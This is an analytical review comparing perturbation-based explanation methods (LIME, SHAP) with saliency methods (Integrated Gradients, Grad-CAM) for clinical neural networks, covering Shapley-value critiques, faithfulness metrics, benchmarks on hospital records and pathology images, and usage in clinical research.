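Explanations can disagree without the method being unstable. For one participant in the UK Biobank study, Salih and colleagues found that LIME showed alcohol consumption pushing the prediction towards a heart attack in two models and away from it in the other two. The four models may really have used alcohol consumption differently.

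Salih and colleagues also describe the Normalized Movement Rate, which measures how much the ranking of features changes as one repeatedly removes the top feature from the model. A lower value means a more stable ranking. On data from a survey of airline passengers, SHAP's rankings scored 0.231 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.445 for a single decision tree. A related procedure that adjusts rankings for correlated features moved "ease of online booking" from fifteenth place to fifth. These figures reflect overlap between the features more than errors in SHAP, because a model that has lost its best feature has to rely on others.

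Fixing the random seed makes LIME's attributions repeatable, but they may still be poor. Running LIME with several seeds and reporting how much the attributions vary is more useful. SHAP values can shift when the patients in the data change, especially if the outcome is rare, so Yang and Liu similarly recommend recomputing them on many random resamples of the patients and reporting the range.

*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* presents a way to reduce the noise in sampled Shapley values. The method calculates the Shapley values of a simple approximation to the model, measures how far estimates from the random sample differ from them, and uses that error to correct the estimate for the model itself. This should work best where the approximation is good, which is also where the model is easiest to explain.

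### When the deciding feature scores zero

Some researchers object to SHAP even when every altered input is realistic, the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two yes-or-no features. Here it is with the numbers rescaled to look like clinical risks:

| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
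| Not on a ventilator | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| On a ventilator | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A patient who is on a ventilator and has a fever has a predicted risk of 0.5. The prediction would still be 0.5 without the fever, and it changes only if the ventilator entry changes.

If all four combinations are equally common, the average risk is 0.45. Knowing about the ventilator first raises the expected risk from 0.45 to 0.5, and the fever then adds nothing. Knowing about the fever first raises it to 0.55, and the ventilator then lowers it to 0.5. The ventilator's contributions are 0.05 and −0.05, so its Shapley value is 0. The fever's contributions are 0 and 0.1, so its Shapley value is 0.05. The fever therefore gets all the credit, even though the ventilator alone determines this patient's prediction and the fever makes no difference to it.

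The zero is the average of two comparisons that cancel out. The ventilator gets 0.1 when compared with a patient who has neither factor, and −0.1 when compared with a patient who has only the fever. A doctor would understand the model better from seeing both comparisons than from seeing their average.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make the same objection using a small decision tree. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. In the example above, the ventilator is relevant and the fever isn't. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, report similar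 examples for continuous models and conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP.

That conclusion goes further than the examples, which prove that the problem can occur but give little evidence of how often it does in networks trained on patient data. When Létoffé and colleagues tested SHAP on six small decision trees in 2024, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, but the trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failings. Shapley values also have a different purpose, which is to divide the gap between this prediction and the average among the features. The fever does help explain why this patient's risk is above average if one doesn't yet know about the ventilator, but hardly any doctor who sees "ventilator: 0" will read it that way.

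Kumar and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the additivity axiom. Without it, Shapley's rule would not be the only possible one. They consider the axiom natural for models that add up separate effects but much less so for others. For example, if a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same credit, even if one has a far more extreme value than the rest.

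### Corrected scores

The critics' solution keeps Shapley's formula but redefines a coalition's value as 1 if fixing its features guarantees the patient's prediction, and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always gets a Shapley value of 0. In the ventilator example, the ventilator alone scores 1, the fever alone scores 0, and both together score 1, so the Shapley values are 1 for the ventilator and 0 for the fever.

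These scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, or by how much. For a continuous output, someone also has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the scores exactly is NP-hard even for some classes of model whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time.

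Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore estimate the scores with nuSHAP. It checks a sample of inputs and accepts a coalition of features if every sampled input that matches the patient on those features has the same prediction. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took an average of 48.9 seconds and SHAP took 281.3. But nuSHAP reused altered inputs that SHAP had already generated, so its time may leave out much of the time needed to run the model.

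The two tools' rankings often had little in common. Average agreement between their top five features, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.84 for a flower dataset with four features, 0.05 for an insurance dataset with 85, and 0 for the digits. These scores show that the tools disagree. Marques-Silva and colleagues also treat them as evidence that SHAP is misleading in practice, but that conclusion depends on accepting their definition of importance.

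The corrected scores don't avoid impossible patients either, because nuSHAP used SHAP's altered inputs in these experiments. It could use real records instead, but few real patients match on many measurements at once, and a coalition that no other patient matches passes the test automatically.

### Do saliency methods escape?

Integrated Gradients also runs the network on altered inputs. It moves from the baseline to the patient's data in small steps, and most of the inputs along the way don't describe a real patient. If the baseline and the patient belong to different categories of a variable, the halfway input is half in each category. For an X-ray with a black baseline, the halfway input is the same image at half the brightness, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

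For ordinary measurements, these points can be much more realistic than KernelSHAP's copies, because all the features move together. Suppose the reference patient is 1.60 metres tall, weighs 64 kilograms and has a BMI of 25, and the patient being explained is 1.80 metres tall, weighs 97.2 kilograms and has a BMI of 30. Halfway along the path, the network receives a height of 1.70 metres, a weight of 80.6 kilograms and a BMI of 27.5, which is close to the correct BMI of 27.9. KernelSHAP may combine the patient's weight with the reference patient's height and BMI, so that the network receives a BMI of 25 when the correct value is 38.

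Even a realistic path doesn't solve the problem of correlated features, because a gradient measures how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. In the temperature example, every point on the path from 0 to 1 has matching Celsius and Fahrenheit readings, so each could come from a real patient. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still give 1 and 0 for *f* = *x*₁, and 3 and −2 for *f* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, the same as marginal Shapley values. The derivatives depend on how the output would change if the two readings stopped agreeing, which never happens in the data. A user who switches to either method also loses the option of conditional values.

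Integrated Gradients gives the same misleading answer as SHAP in the ventilator example. Suppose a network computes 0.2 + 0.3*V* + 0.4*F* − 0.4*VF*, where *V* is the ventilator and *F* the fever. When averaged over the four types of patient as baselines, Integrated Gradients gives 0 for the ventilator and 0.05 for the fever. The plain gradient is −0.1 for the ventilator and 0 for the fever, which correctly shows that the fever makes no difference to this patient's prediction. But the plain gradient fails in other cases, such as when the output has levelled off.

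Sarpong and Commey list several attempts to improve on the straight path: paths that adapt to the model, paths through blurred versions of an image, and paths from a generative model. These may keep the intermediate inputs more realistic, but the user has to choose and report a path as well as a baseline.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM avoid large alterations because they run the network only on the patient's own data. Like Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, they also use no random sampling, so repeated runs give the same result. For a network with thousands of inputs, this repeatability is an advantage over LIME and over KernelSHAP with a modest number of samples.

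There is therefore good reason to distrust LIME and ungrouped KernelSHAP on large clinical networks, because they rely on altered inputs, but this is a much weaker reason to trust Integrated Gradients. On a small tabular dataset, SHAP may have no disadvantage if it groups correlated measurements and uses enough coalitions.

One experiment could show how much the altered inputs matter. Researchers would train the same clinical network twenty times from different random starting weights and keep the versions that make nearly identical predictions for real patients. They would then explain each network's predictions for the same patients with KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, using the same reference patients for both methods and enough KernelSHAP coalitions to make sampling error negligible. Since the networks agree on real patients, large differences between their attributions would come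 mostly from how they behave on inputs unlike real patients. If KernelSHAP's attributions varied much more between networks than those of Integrated Gradients, researchers would have a reason besides speed to prefer the saliency method. If both varied equally, the saliency method's only advantages would be speed and repeatability, and grouping correlated inputs would matter more than the choice of method.

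## How the methods compare on the same clinical networks

Several research groups have compared perturbation-based and saliency methods on the same clinical networks, with results that look contradictory. SHAP did worse than Integrated Gradients in a 2026 comparison on hospital records, but it was the most faithful method in another 2026 comparison, on pathology images. In a 2022 study of intensive-care patients, one version of SHAP did no better than random numbers. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the explanations and which version of SHAP they ran.

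### How researchers score explanations

Nobody knows which features a deep network actually relies on, so most tests of an explanation remove features and measure how the output changes. Fan and colleagues used two such measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the researcher removes the features that the explanation ranks as important. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the researcher removes the unimportant features instead. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

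The two-factor risk model used earlier shows how the scores work:

risk = 0.1 + 0.2*A* + 0.1*B* + 0.3*AB*

The patient has both factors and a risk of 0.7. Removing *A* lowers the risk by 0.5, and removing *B* lowers it by 0.4. An explanation that ranks *A* first therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.4. Fan and colleagues multiplied comprehensiveness by (1 − sufficiency), which gives this explanation a score of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An explanation that ranks *B* first scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

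Scores like these depend on the order of the features, not the size of their attributions. The plain gradient and the Shapley values both rank *A* first here, so they get the same score, even though the plain gradient's attributions add up to 0.9 and the two factors raise the risk by only 0.6.

A deletion curve plots the model's output as features are removed one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. Some researchers instead report the average fall from the original output over all the steps, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). In the risk model, removing *A* and then *B* takes the risk from 0.7 to 0.2 and then 0.1, an average fall of 0.55. If *B* is removed first, the average fall is 0.5. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and plots the output as features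 are restored, highest-ranked first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

For images, researchers can also compare the heatmap with an area that an expert has marked. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area inside both regions divided by the area inside at least one. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the expert and the heatmap each mark 100 pixels and 60 of them coincide, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, and the Dice coefficient is 120/200, or 0.6. Both measure plausibility, so a heatmap that correctly showed a network relying on a metal marker outside the expert's area would score zero.

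### The trouble with removing features

The removal tests share the main fault of LIME and KernelSHAP, because they too run the network on records unlike any real patient's. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, explain that the network's output may fall because the altered input is unlike the data it was trained on, rather than because useful information is missing. A high score may then mean only that the method is good at finding features whose removal disrupts the network's output.

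One remedy is to retrain the network on the altered records, a procedure known as remove-and-retrain (ROAR). Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) used it in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, the published version of MIMIC-IF. They replaced each patient's highest-ranked values with averages in both the training and test records, trained a new network on the altered records, and measured how much worse its predictions were. Because the new network was trained on records with missing information, such records are no longer unfamiliar inputs when it is tested.

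But Turbé and colleagues object that the retrained network may use different features from the one the researcher wanted to explain. For example, the record from the previous section lists body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a network might read only the Celsius value. A correct explanation would rank Celsius first. After the researcher removed it, the retrained network would learn to use Fahrenheit and predict as well as before, so the correct explanation would get a bad score. An explanation that wrongly split the credit between the two readings would score better, because the researcher would soon remove both.

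Intensive-care data contain much of this redundancy. One of Meng and colleagues' networks had an AUC of 0.938 on the full records. When they removed values at random and retrained, the AUC still averaged 0.909 across removal levels up to 100 per cent. Remove-and-retrain therefore partly measures how well other values can replace the missing ones.

Turbé and colleagues' solution is to corrupt random parts of the data while training the original network and use the same kind of corruption in the test. The network learns to handle corrupted inputs, so it doesn't have to be retrained for the test. This works for a new network, but a hospital can't apply it to one it already uses.

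Another approach is to create artificial data with a signal in known places. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) planted a signal in some cells of artificial records with 50 variables and 50 time steps. They could replace a removed value with a new one drawn from the process that generated the original, so the altered records stayed realistic. They also measured precision, the share of highlighted cells that contained signal, and recall, the share of signal cells that the method highlighted.

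Ismail and colleagues found that, in most cases, the methods whose deletion curves fell fastest had the lowest precision and recall. Precision and recall are imperfect too because, as they acknowledge, a network may need only part of the planted signal. An explanation that correctly left out the unused part would have lower recall. Still, their results make it hard to treat a steep deletion curve as proof of a correct explanation.

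### Nine comparisons on hospital records

Fan and colleagues' benchmark, published in March 2026, is the most direct test of KernelSHAP and LIME against saliency methods on patient records. It uses MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and three prediction tasks: death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each task, Fan and colleagues trained StageNet (a recurrent network), a transformer, and StageAttn (StageNet with an added attention layer) on diagnosis codes and laboratory results.

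That makes nine combinations of network and task. Gradient-weighted attention needs an attention layer, so they could test it on only six of them. They also included GIM, a recent gradient method that changes the backward pass through attention layers, and used random attributions as a control. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task because SHAP and LIME were slow.

The table shows in how many combinations the method on the left scored higher than the method at the top.

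| | Gradient-weighted attention | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | DeepLIFT | GIM | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 of 6 | – | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 1 of 6 | 2 of 9 | – | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | – | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
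| GIM | 0 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | – | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| LIME | 1 of 6 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | – | 6 of 9 |

LIME did worse than Integrated Gradients in every combination and worse than random attributions in three. SHAP always did better than random attributions, but did worse than Integrated Gradients in seven of the nine combinations. Gradient-weighted attention had the best record overall. Its one poor result was on the transformer that predicted length of stay, which Fan and colleagues blamed on that network's weak training. The transformer's predictions were right only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 59 per cent for the other two networks.

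Nine combinations is a small sample. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least seven of nine about 9 per cent of the time by luck, and at least four of six about 34 per cent of the time. The case against LIME is therefore strong and the case against SHAP is reasonable, but gradient-weighted attention's lead over Integrated Gradients could easily be chance. Narrow and large wins also count equally in the table.

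The ketoacidosis task adds less to the comparison than it seems to, because most of its explanations must concern patients the network correctly predicted would not develop the condition. The networks' accuracy figures suggest that fewer than one patient in 200 developed it, so 1,000 random samples would include only a handful who did. Doctors are more likely to want an explanation when the network predicts that a patient will develop the condition.

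DeepLIFT did worse than its popularity would suggest. All three times it did worse than random attributions, the network used attention. Fan and colleagues think this is because later parts of such a network can compensate for a change in an earlier part, which DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer rules don't account for.

### Is 300 hours infeasible?

Fan and colleagues call KernelSHAP and LIME "computationally infeasible" for clinical time series. They estimate 300 hours for SHAP and 64 hours for LIME, or about 8 and 1.7 seconds per patient. A doctor who needs an explanation for one patient could wait that long, and a developer with ten processors could finish the SHAP explanations in 30 hours.

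The word is even less apt given the time for Integrated Gradients, which was only 36 per cent faster than LIME. It would need about 41 hours for the same patients if "faster" means less time, or 47 if it means higher speed. Fan and colleagues accept this in exchange for better explanations, but if 64 hours rules a method out, 41 hours is still a long time. Of the methods they recommend, only gradient-weighted attention is fast, at about three hours.

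LIME also had only 200 altered copies per patient to work with. With its usual 5,000, it might well have beaten random attributions more often, but it would have taken about 25 times as long, or 42 seconds per patient and 1,600 hours for all patients. Fan and colleagues don't report how many coalitions SHAP used. If each one took as long as one of LIME's copies, 8 seconds would be enough for about 940, which is a small sample for a record with hundreds of codes.

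In the benchmark, SHAP took about seven times as long as Integrated Gradients and still did worse in most of the comparisons, while LIME took longer than Integrated Gradients and did worse in all of them. The benchmark doesn't show that SHAP is less faithful than Integrated Gradients when it has enough coalitions, but a researcher with a few seconds per patient and access to the network's weights would do better to use Integrated Gradients. This is a stronger argument for saliency methods than the claim that LIME and SHAP can't be run.

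### Timings on pathology images

The difference in speed is much larger for images. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared explanations for three convolutional networks that detect breast cancer cells in 96-by-96-pixel patches of lymph node tissue. One of the methods, Grad-CAM++, is a version of Grad-CAM that gives each position in a feature map its own weight, which helps when the tumour is in several places.

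LIME made 10,000 altered copies of each patch. One version of LIME averaged the results from three ways of dividing the patch into regions, and the other used square grids of seven sizes. The SHAP method was DeepSHAP, which used 200 patches of healthy tissue as its background set.

The times below are averages for one explanation on a fast graphics processor. Slide times are the time per patch multiplied by the number of patches in a slide, typically 10,000 to 50,000. AOPC is averaged over the three networks, while IoU is for the most accurate one.

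| Method | Seconds per patch | Time per slide | AOPC | IoU with pathologists' markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 7 to 33 minutes | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.06 | 10 to 50 minutes | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| LIME, square grids | 8.3 | 23 to 115 hours | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| DeepSHAP | 14.2 | 39 to 197 hours | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| LIME, averaged | 31.7 | 88 to 440 hours | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Averaged LIME took more than 500 times as long as Grad-CAM++ and scored lower on both measures. It can fairly be called "infeasible" for whole slides. DeepSHAP was the most faithful method on the insertion and deletion curves and on AOPC, but it was slow for a method that samples no coalitions, because each explanation requires comparing the patch with all 200 background images.

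LIME ran faster than expected from its number of forward passes. Grad-CAM needs the equivalent of fewer than three passes and took 0.04 seconds, so a single pass must have taken at least 13 milliseconds. At that speed, 10,000 copies run one at a time would have taken over two minutes, but LIME with square grids finished in 8.3 seconds because a graphics processor can handle many copies at once. Costa da Silva timed Grad-CAM++ one patch at a time, but a laboratory could also process many patches together, so the estimate of 10 to 50 minutes for a whole slide is probably too high.

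Hardly anyone needs an explanation for every patch, since most show healthy tissue. For a pathologist checking the 100 most suspicious patches on a slide, Grad-CAM++ would take 6 seconds, LIME with square grids 14 minutes, DeepSHAP 24 minutes and averaged LIME 53 minutes. Costa da Silva also proposes explaining only some patches, using Grad-CAM++ for every patch that the network labels as cancer and SHAP only on request, when the network is unsure.

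LIME also worked poorly on patches that were entirely tumour. Hiding one region barely changes the prediction if the rest of the patch contains the same evidence, so every region gets a low score. Grad-CAM++ and DeepSHAP still gave clear attributions for these patches. The faithfulness test may also have put LIME at a disadvantage, because LIME hid regions by turning them black, while the test replaced pixels with the average colour of the image.

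I would put less weight on the small differences in the scores. Costa da Silva reports that Grad-CAM++'s lead over averaged LIME and DeepSHAP in overlap with the pathologists was not statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own confidence intervals, which come from 2,847 patches and don't overlap. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and its overlap with the pathologists, but the published averages give about 0.5. These discrepancies don't affect the timings, which differ by very large amounts.

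### Which SHAP did they run?

The two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about SHAP, but they tested different algorithms. Fan and colleagues ran KernelSHAP, while Costa da Silva ran DeepSHAP, which is really a saliency method. In both studies, the most faithful method was one that used the inside of the network. (Plain Grad-CAM, which scored below both versions of LIME, shows that access to the inside is no guarantee.)

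In an older study, Meng and colleagues ran several versions on the same networks, and their results show how much the version matters. They predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data on 43,005 intensive-care stays, with 164 features per hour, or 3,936 inputs per stay. The table shows the retrained networks' area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that suits rare outcomes, averaged over all levels of removal. Lower numbers are better because they mean the method had found the values the networks needed.

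| Method | LSTM | Temporal convolutional network | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |
| Feature ablation | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.561 | 0.592 | 0.600 | 0.470 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.569 | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.554 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.628 | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
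| Random ranking | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |

(An LSTM is a common type of recurrent network, and the IMV-LSTM is a variant that also learns how much attention to give each variable.)

On the IMV-LSTM, GradientSHAP did about as well as Integrated Gradients, while sampled Shapley values did no better than a random ranking. GradientSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate SHAP values, so the difference between them is most likely due to sampling error. With 3,936 inputs, a single random order of the features takes 3,937 runs of the network. Meng and colleagues describe averaging over "some random permutations", and only a few would leave too much noise to rank so many small attributions.

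The top two rows are more awkward for supporters of saliency methods, because ArchDetect and feature ablation both work by altering the input. Feature ablation replaces one of the patient's values at a time and records how much the output changes. ArchDetect starts from a record of zeros, puts in one of the patient's values at a time, divides the change in output by the change in the value, and squares the result. In the two-factor risk model, ablation gives 0.5 to *A* and 0.4 to *B*, while ArchDetect gives 0.04 and 0.01. Unlike Shapley's rule, neither method shares out interactions fairly, and because ArchDetect squares its results, you can't tell from them whether a value raised or lowered the risk.

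Yet they beat Integrated Gradients by a wide margin on every one of these networks, and each needs only 3,937 forward passes, or about four seconds per patient at a millisecond per pass. The result comes from a remove-and-retrain test, which has many problems, and both methods resemble the test because they also change individual values. But the margin is large enough that benchmarks of clinical networks should include both methods, and Fan and colleagues' benchmark did not. Altering inputs may be less of a handicap than LIME's poor record suggests.

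Even if deaths in intensive care have only one true set of causes, networks can reach similar predictions from different inputs, especially when the records contain so much duplicate information. I therefore find Meng and colleagues' further argument for ArchDetect weak. Its 50 most important features overlapped heavily from one network to another, and they consider this necessary for a correct method because, in their view, there is only one true set of important features.

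### When the score favours SHAP by design

Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about SHAP in *An Empirical Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Clinical Data*. They compared six explanation methods on data from patients with traumatic brain injury and judged SHAP the most stable and the most faithful to the model.

They measured fidelity mainly by whether the attributions add up to the model's output. For one patient, whose output was 0.6, SHAP's attributions added up to exactly 0.6 and LIME's to 0.44. But SHAP is built so that its attributions always add up to the output. In the two-factor risk model, attributions of 0.1 for *A* and 0.5 for *B* also have the right total, although they rank the factors in the wrong order. A correct total is useful for presenting an explanation as a sum, but it is very weak evidence of which features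 the network used.

The judgement on stability rests largely on SHAP having fewer important settings to choose, which is convenient. LIME's users must choose how many features it may use, and two methods that don't produce attributions were sensitive to their settings: Anchors, which gives if-then rules, and counterfactual examples, which show an altered patient with a different prediction. But having few settings doesn't show how much SHAP's attributions vary when the sampling is repeated.

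The models were also small. One was a support vector machine, which isn't a deep network, trained on 900 patients. The other was an LSTM that predicted dangerous rises in pressure inside the skull, using nine variables from only 16 patients, whose data were divided into 2,880 two-hour windows. The comparison is reasonable evidence that SHAP is easier to use than LIME on data like these. It included no gradient methods, so we can't use it to judge whether SHAP is better than Integrated Gradients.

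For one patient in the LSTM data, SHAP assigned nearly all the importance of one pressure reading to the last 12 time steps, while LIME spread it over the whole window. Nayebi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they let LIME use every feature instead of limiting it to a few. They also criticize both methods for not showing why the last readings mattered, since a falling heart rate and one that is still high could produce the same attributions.

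### The network can matter more than the method

Ismail and colleagues tested ten methods, including Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and sampled Shapley values, on 70 artificial datasets. Precision and recall depended more on the network than on the method, and no method was clearly better than the rest. Most methods could find the right time step but highlighted nearly every variable at that step, whether or not it contained signal. For an intensive-care patient, such a method would correctly highlight three in the morning without showing whether the problem was blood pressure or oxygen.

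The effect of the network isn't consistent across studies either. In Ismail and colleagues' deletion tests, plain gradients produced the steepest falls on temporal convolutional networks, but no method stood out from a random ranking on an LSTM. In Meng and colleagues' tests, gradient methods worked on the LSTM but did only about as well as random on the temporal convolutional network. The first study used artificial data without retraining and the second used patient records with retraining, so either difference could explain the conflicting results.

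Turbé and colleagues used KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and sampled Shapley values to explain a transformer's diagnosis from one patient's electrocardiogram. The four maps were strikingly different, even though all the methods but DeepLIFT are meant to estimate Shapley values.

Ismail and colleagues substantially improved saliency maps for time series with a method called temporal saliency rescaling. It masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole saliency map changes. For the time steps that matter, it does the same with each variable and multiplies the two results. These extra maps use up much of the time that saliency methods save. If ten of the 48 hours matter in the intensive-care network, which has 76 inputs per hour, the method needs 48 maps for the hours, 760 for the individual inputs and one for the original record. With plain gradients, these 809 maps take as much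 computation as about 2,400 forward passes, which is still less than LIME needs. With 50-step Integrated Gradients, they take as much as about 121,000, or 13 times as many as KernelSHAP needs with one reference patient.

Ismail's and Meng's studies are several years old, and neither covers gradient-weighted attention. Newer benchmarks have tried to cover more kinds of networks and data. According to Fan and colleagues, BenchXAI (2025), which covers several kinds of biomedical data, includes different tasks but doesn't compare networks and tasks in combination. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues criticize earlier work on images because most of it stays within one family of networks or one dataset. They tested 11 methods on three types of network and ten medical image datasets.

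A hospital therefore can't safely assume that a published benchmark's ranking of methods holds for its own network. It can repeat the test, though, because Fan and colleagues have released their code and Integrated Gradients could explain a sample of 1,000 patients in about 20 minutes. The most useful part to copy may be the comparison with random attributions, since a method that does no better than random on the hospital's own network isn't worth using, however fast it is.

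## What clinical researchers use, and the reasons they give

Only some clinical researchers fit the common account, in which they began with LIME and SHAP, found them too slow for deep networks and switched to saliency methods. Researchers who work with medical images mostly used saliency methods from the start. Some who work with coded patient histories reported choosing a saliency method over SHAP because SHAP needed more computation. For tables of patient data, SHAP is still the usual choice, even for some neural networks.

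### Heatmaps came first in imaging

Simonyan and colleagues published their gradient heatmaps in 2013, three years before LIME and four before SHAP. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of explaining a prediction by its derivatives to papers from 2009 and 2010.

Class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, appeared in 2016, the same year as LIME. They work on convolutional networks that calculate the score for a disease by averaging each of the last feature maps over the whole image and taking a weighted sum of the averages, with learned weights. A class activation map is the sum of the feature maps themselves, with the same weights, so its values average to the network's score, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM also uses a weighted sum of feature maps, but it calculates the weights from gradients, which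 requires a backward pass that class activation maps don't need.

CheXNet, a chest X-ray network from Stanford, used class activation maps in 2017 to show which areas contributed most to a prediction of pneumonia. SHAP came out the same year, so CheXNet's developers almost certainly didn't adopt it and then give it up. They could have used LIME, but class activation maps would have been the obvious choice even if LIME had been just as fast.

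### An early case from hospital records

Early researchers also used methods other than LIME and SHAP to explain networks for patient records. In their survey of earlier work, Hardt and colleagues mention networks explained by attention weights and by removing features, along with simpler models that imitate a network. Their own 2019 study used gradients.

Hardt and colleagues wanted to explain hospital alerts that go off when a patient's predicted risk of dying rises sharply. The doctor may have dozens or hundreds of new results to look through, and needs to know what has changed since the last visit. An ordinary attribution explains why the risk is high but not why it has risen, so they used Integrated Gradients with the patient's own earlier measurements as the baseline.

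Suppose a patient's temperature is 99 °F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm, and the doctor last saw the patient at 1:30. The baseline keeps the first two readings and replaces the later two with 100.1, as if nothing had changed since the visit. The first two readings are the same in the patient's record and the baseline, so they get attributions of zero, and the explanation covers only the readings taken after the visit.

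One intensive-care doctor and two medical students then rated the explanations for 40 alerts. Each method picked three recent results, and the raters judged whether these showed that the patient was getting worse.

| Method | Share of results that raters accepted |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with the patient's earlier values as baseline | 0.57 |
| Odds ratios, recent results only | 0.52 |
| Attention weights, recent results only | 0.33 |
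| Plain gradients, recent results only | 0.31 |
| Random recent results | 0.24 |

Integrated Gradients did much better than plain gradients, but its lead over odds ratios is well within the margin of error. An odds ratio measures how strongly a result is associated with death across all patients, and is calculated without using the network. The alerts and the explanations also came from different models, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may therefore be unfaithful to the alerts. The ratings show which results seemed relevant to the raters, but are not evidence of which results the alerting model used.

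Hardt and colleagues list LIME and SHAP among methods that need only a model's outputs, but didn't include either in the comparison. They don't give speed as a reason for using gradients. They could have used KernelSHAP to answer the same question, with the patient's earlier values as its single reference record.

### What the reviews have counted

The type of data best predicts which method researchers use. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) covers 127 studies of networks and other models that classify photographs of the mouth. Of these studies, 31 used Grad-CAM, 5 used attention maps, 3 used other saliency maps, 3 used SHAP and 1 used LIME. Most of the studies (80) used no explanation method.

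*Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation. Of these, 21 used SHAP, about 12 used Grad-CAM and about 11 used LIME. The imaging studies mostly used heatmaps, especially Grad-CAM, while the diagnosis and rehabilitation studies, which relied more on tables of measurements, mostly used SHAP and LIME. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) found the same division in 62 studies. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP were less common. These results fit the review of tabular patient records described earlier, in which 63 of 76 studies used SHAP.

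The largest of these reviews, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026), covers 371 studies of cancer scans published between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 305 relied entirely on explanations added after training. Of those 305, 163 used visual explanations such as heatmaps and 111 used scores for the importance of features. Some imaging models don't take in pixels, which may explain why the second group is so large. In radiomics, software first measures a tumour's shape and texture, and a model such as a random forest then makes a prediction from the table of measurements. Researchers can explain that model with the same tools they would use for blood tests. The two categories don't correspond exactly to Grad-CAM and SHAP, because Fotopoulos and colleagues also count scores for pixels as feature importance.

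### What the counts can show about motive

These reviews list researchers as Grad-CAM users whether they rejected SHAP as too slow or never considered it. The type of data also tends to determine the type of model. Researchers usually use convolutional networks for images, where Grad-CAM is available and KernelSHAP is slow, and often use decision trees for tables, where TreeSHAP is almost instant. The counts would be the same whether researchers cared only about speed or used whatever was customary for their kind of data.

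Abbas and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of studies reported how long their explanations took to run or discussed whether the method would scale. This is weak evidence that computing time did not decide most choices of method. If it had, one might expect more researchers to mention it, but a researcher who has heard that SHAP is slow may avoid it without timing it.

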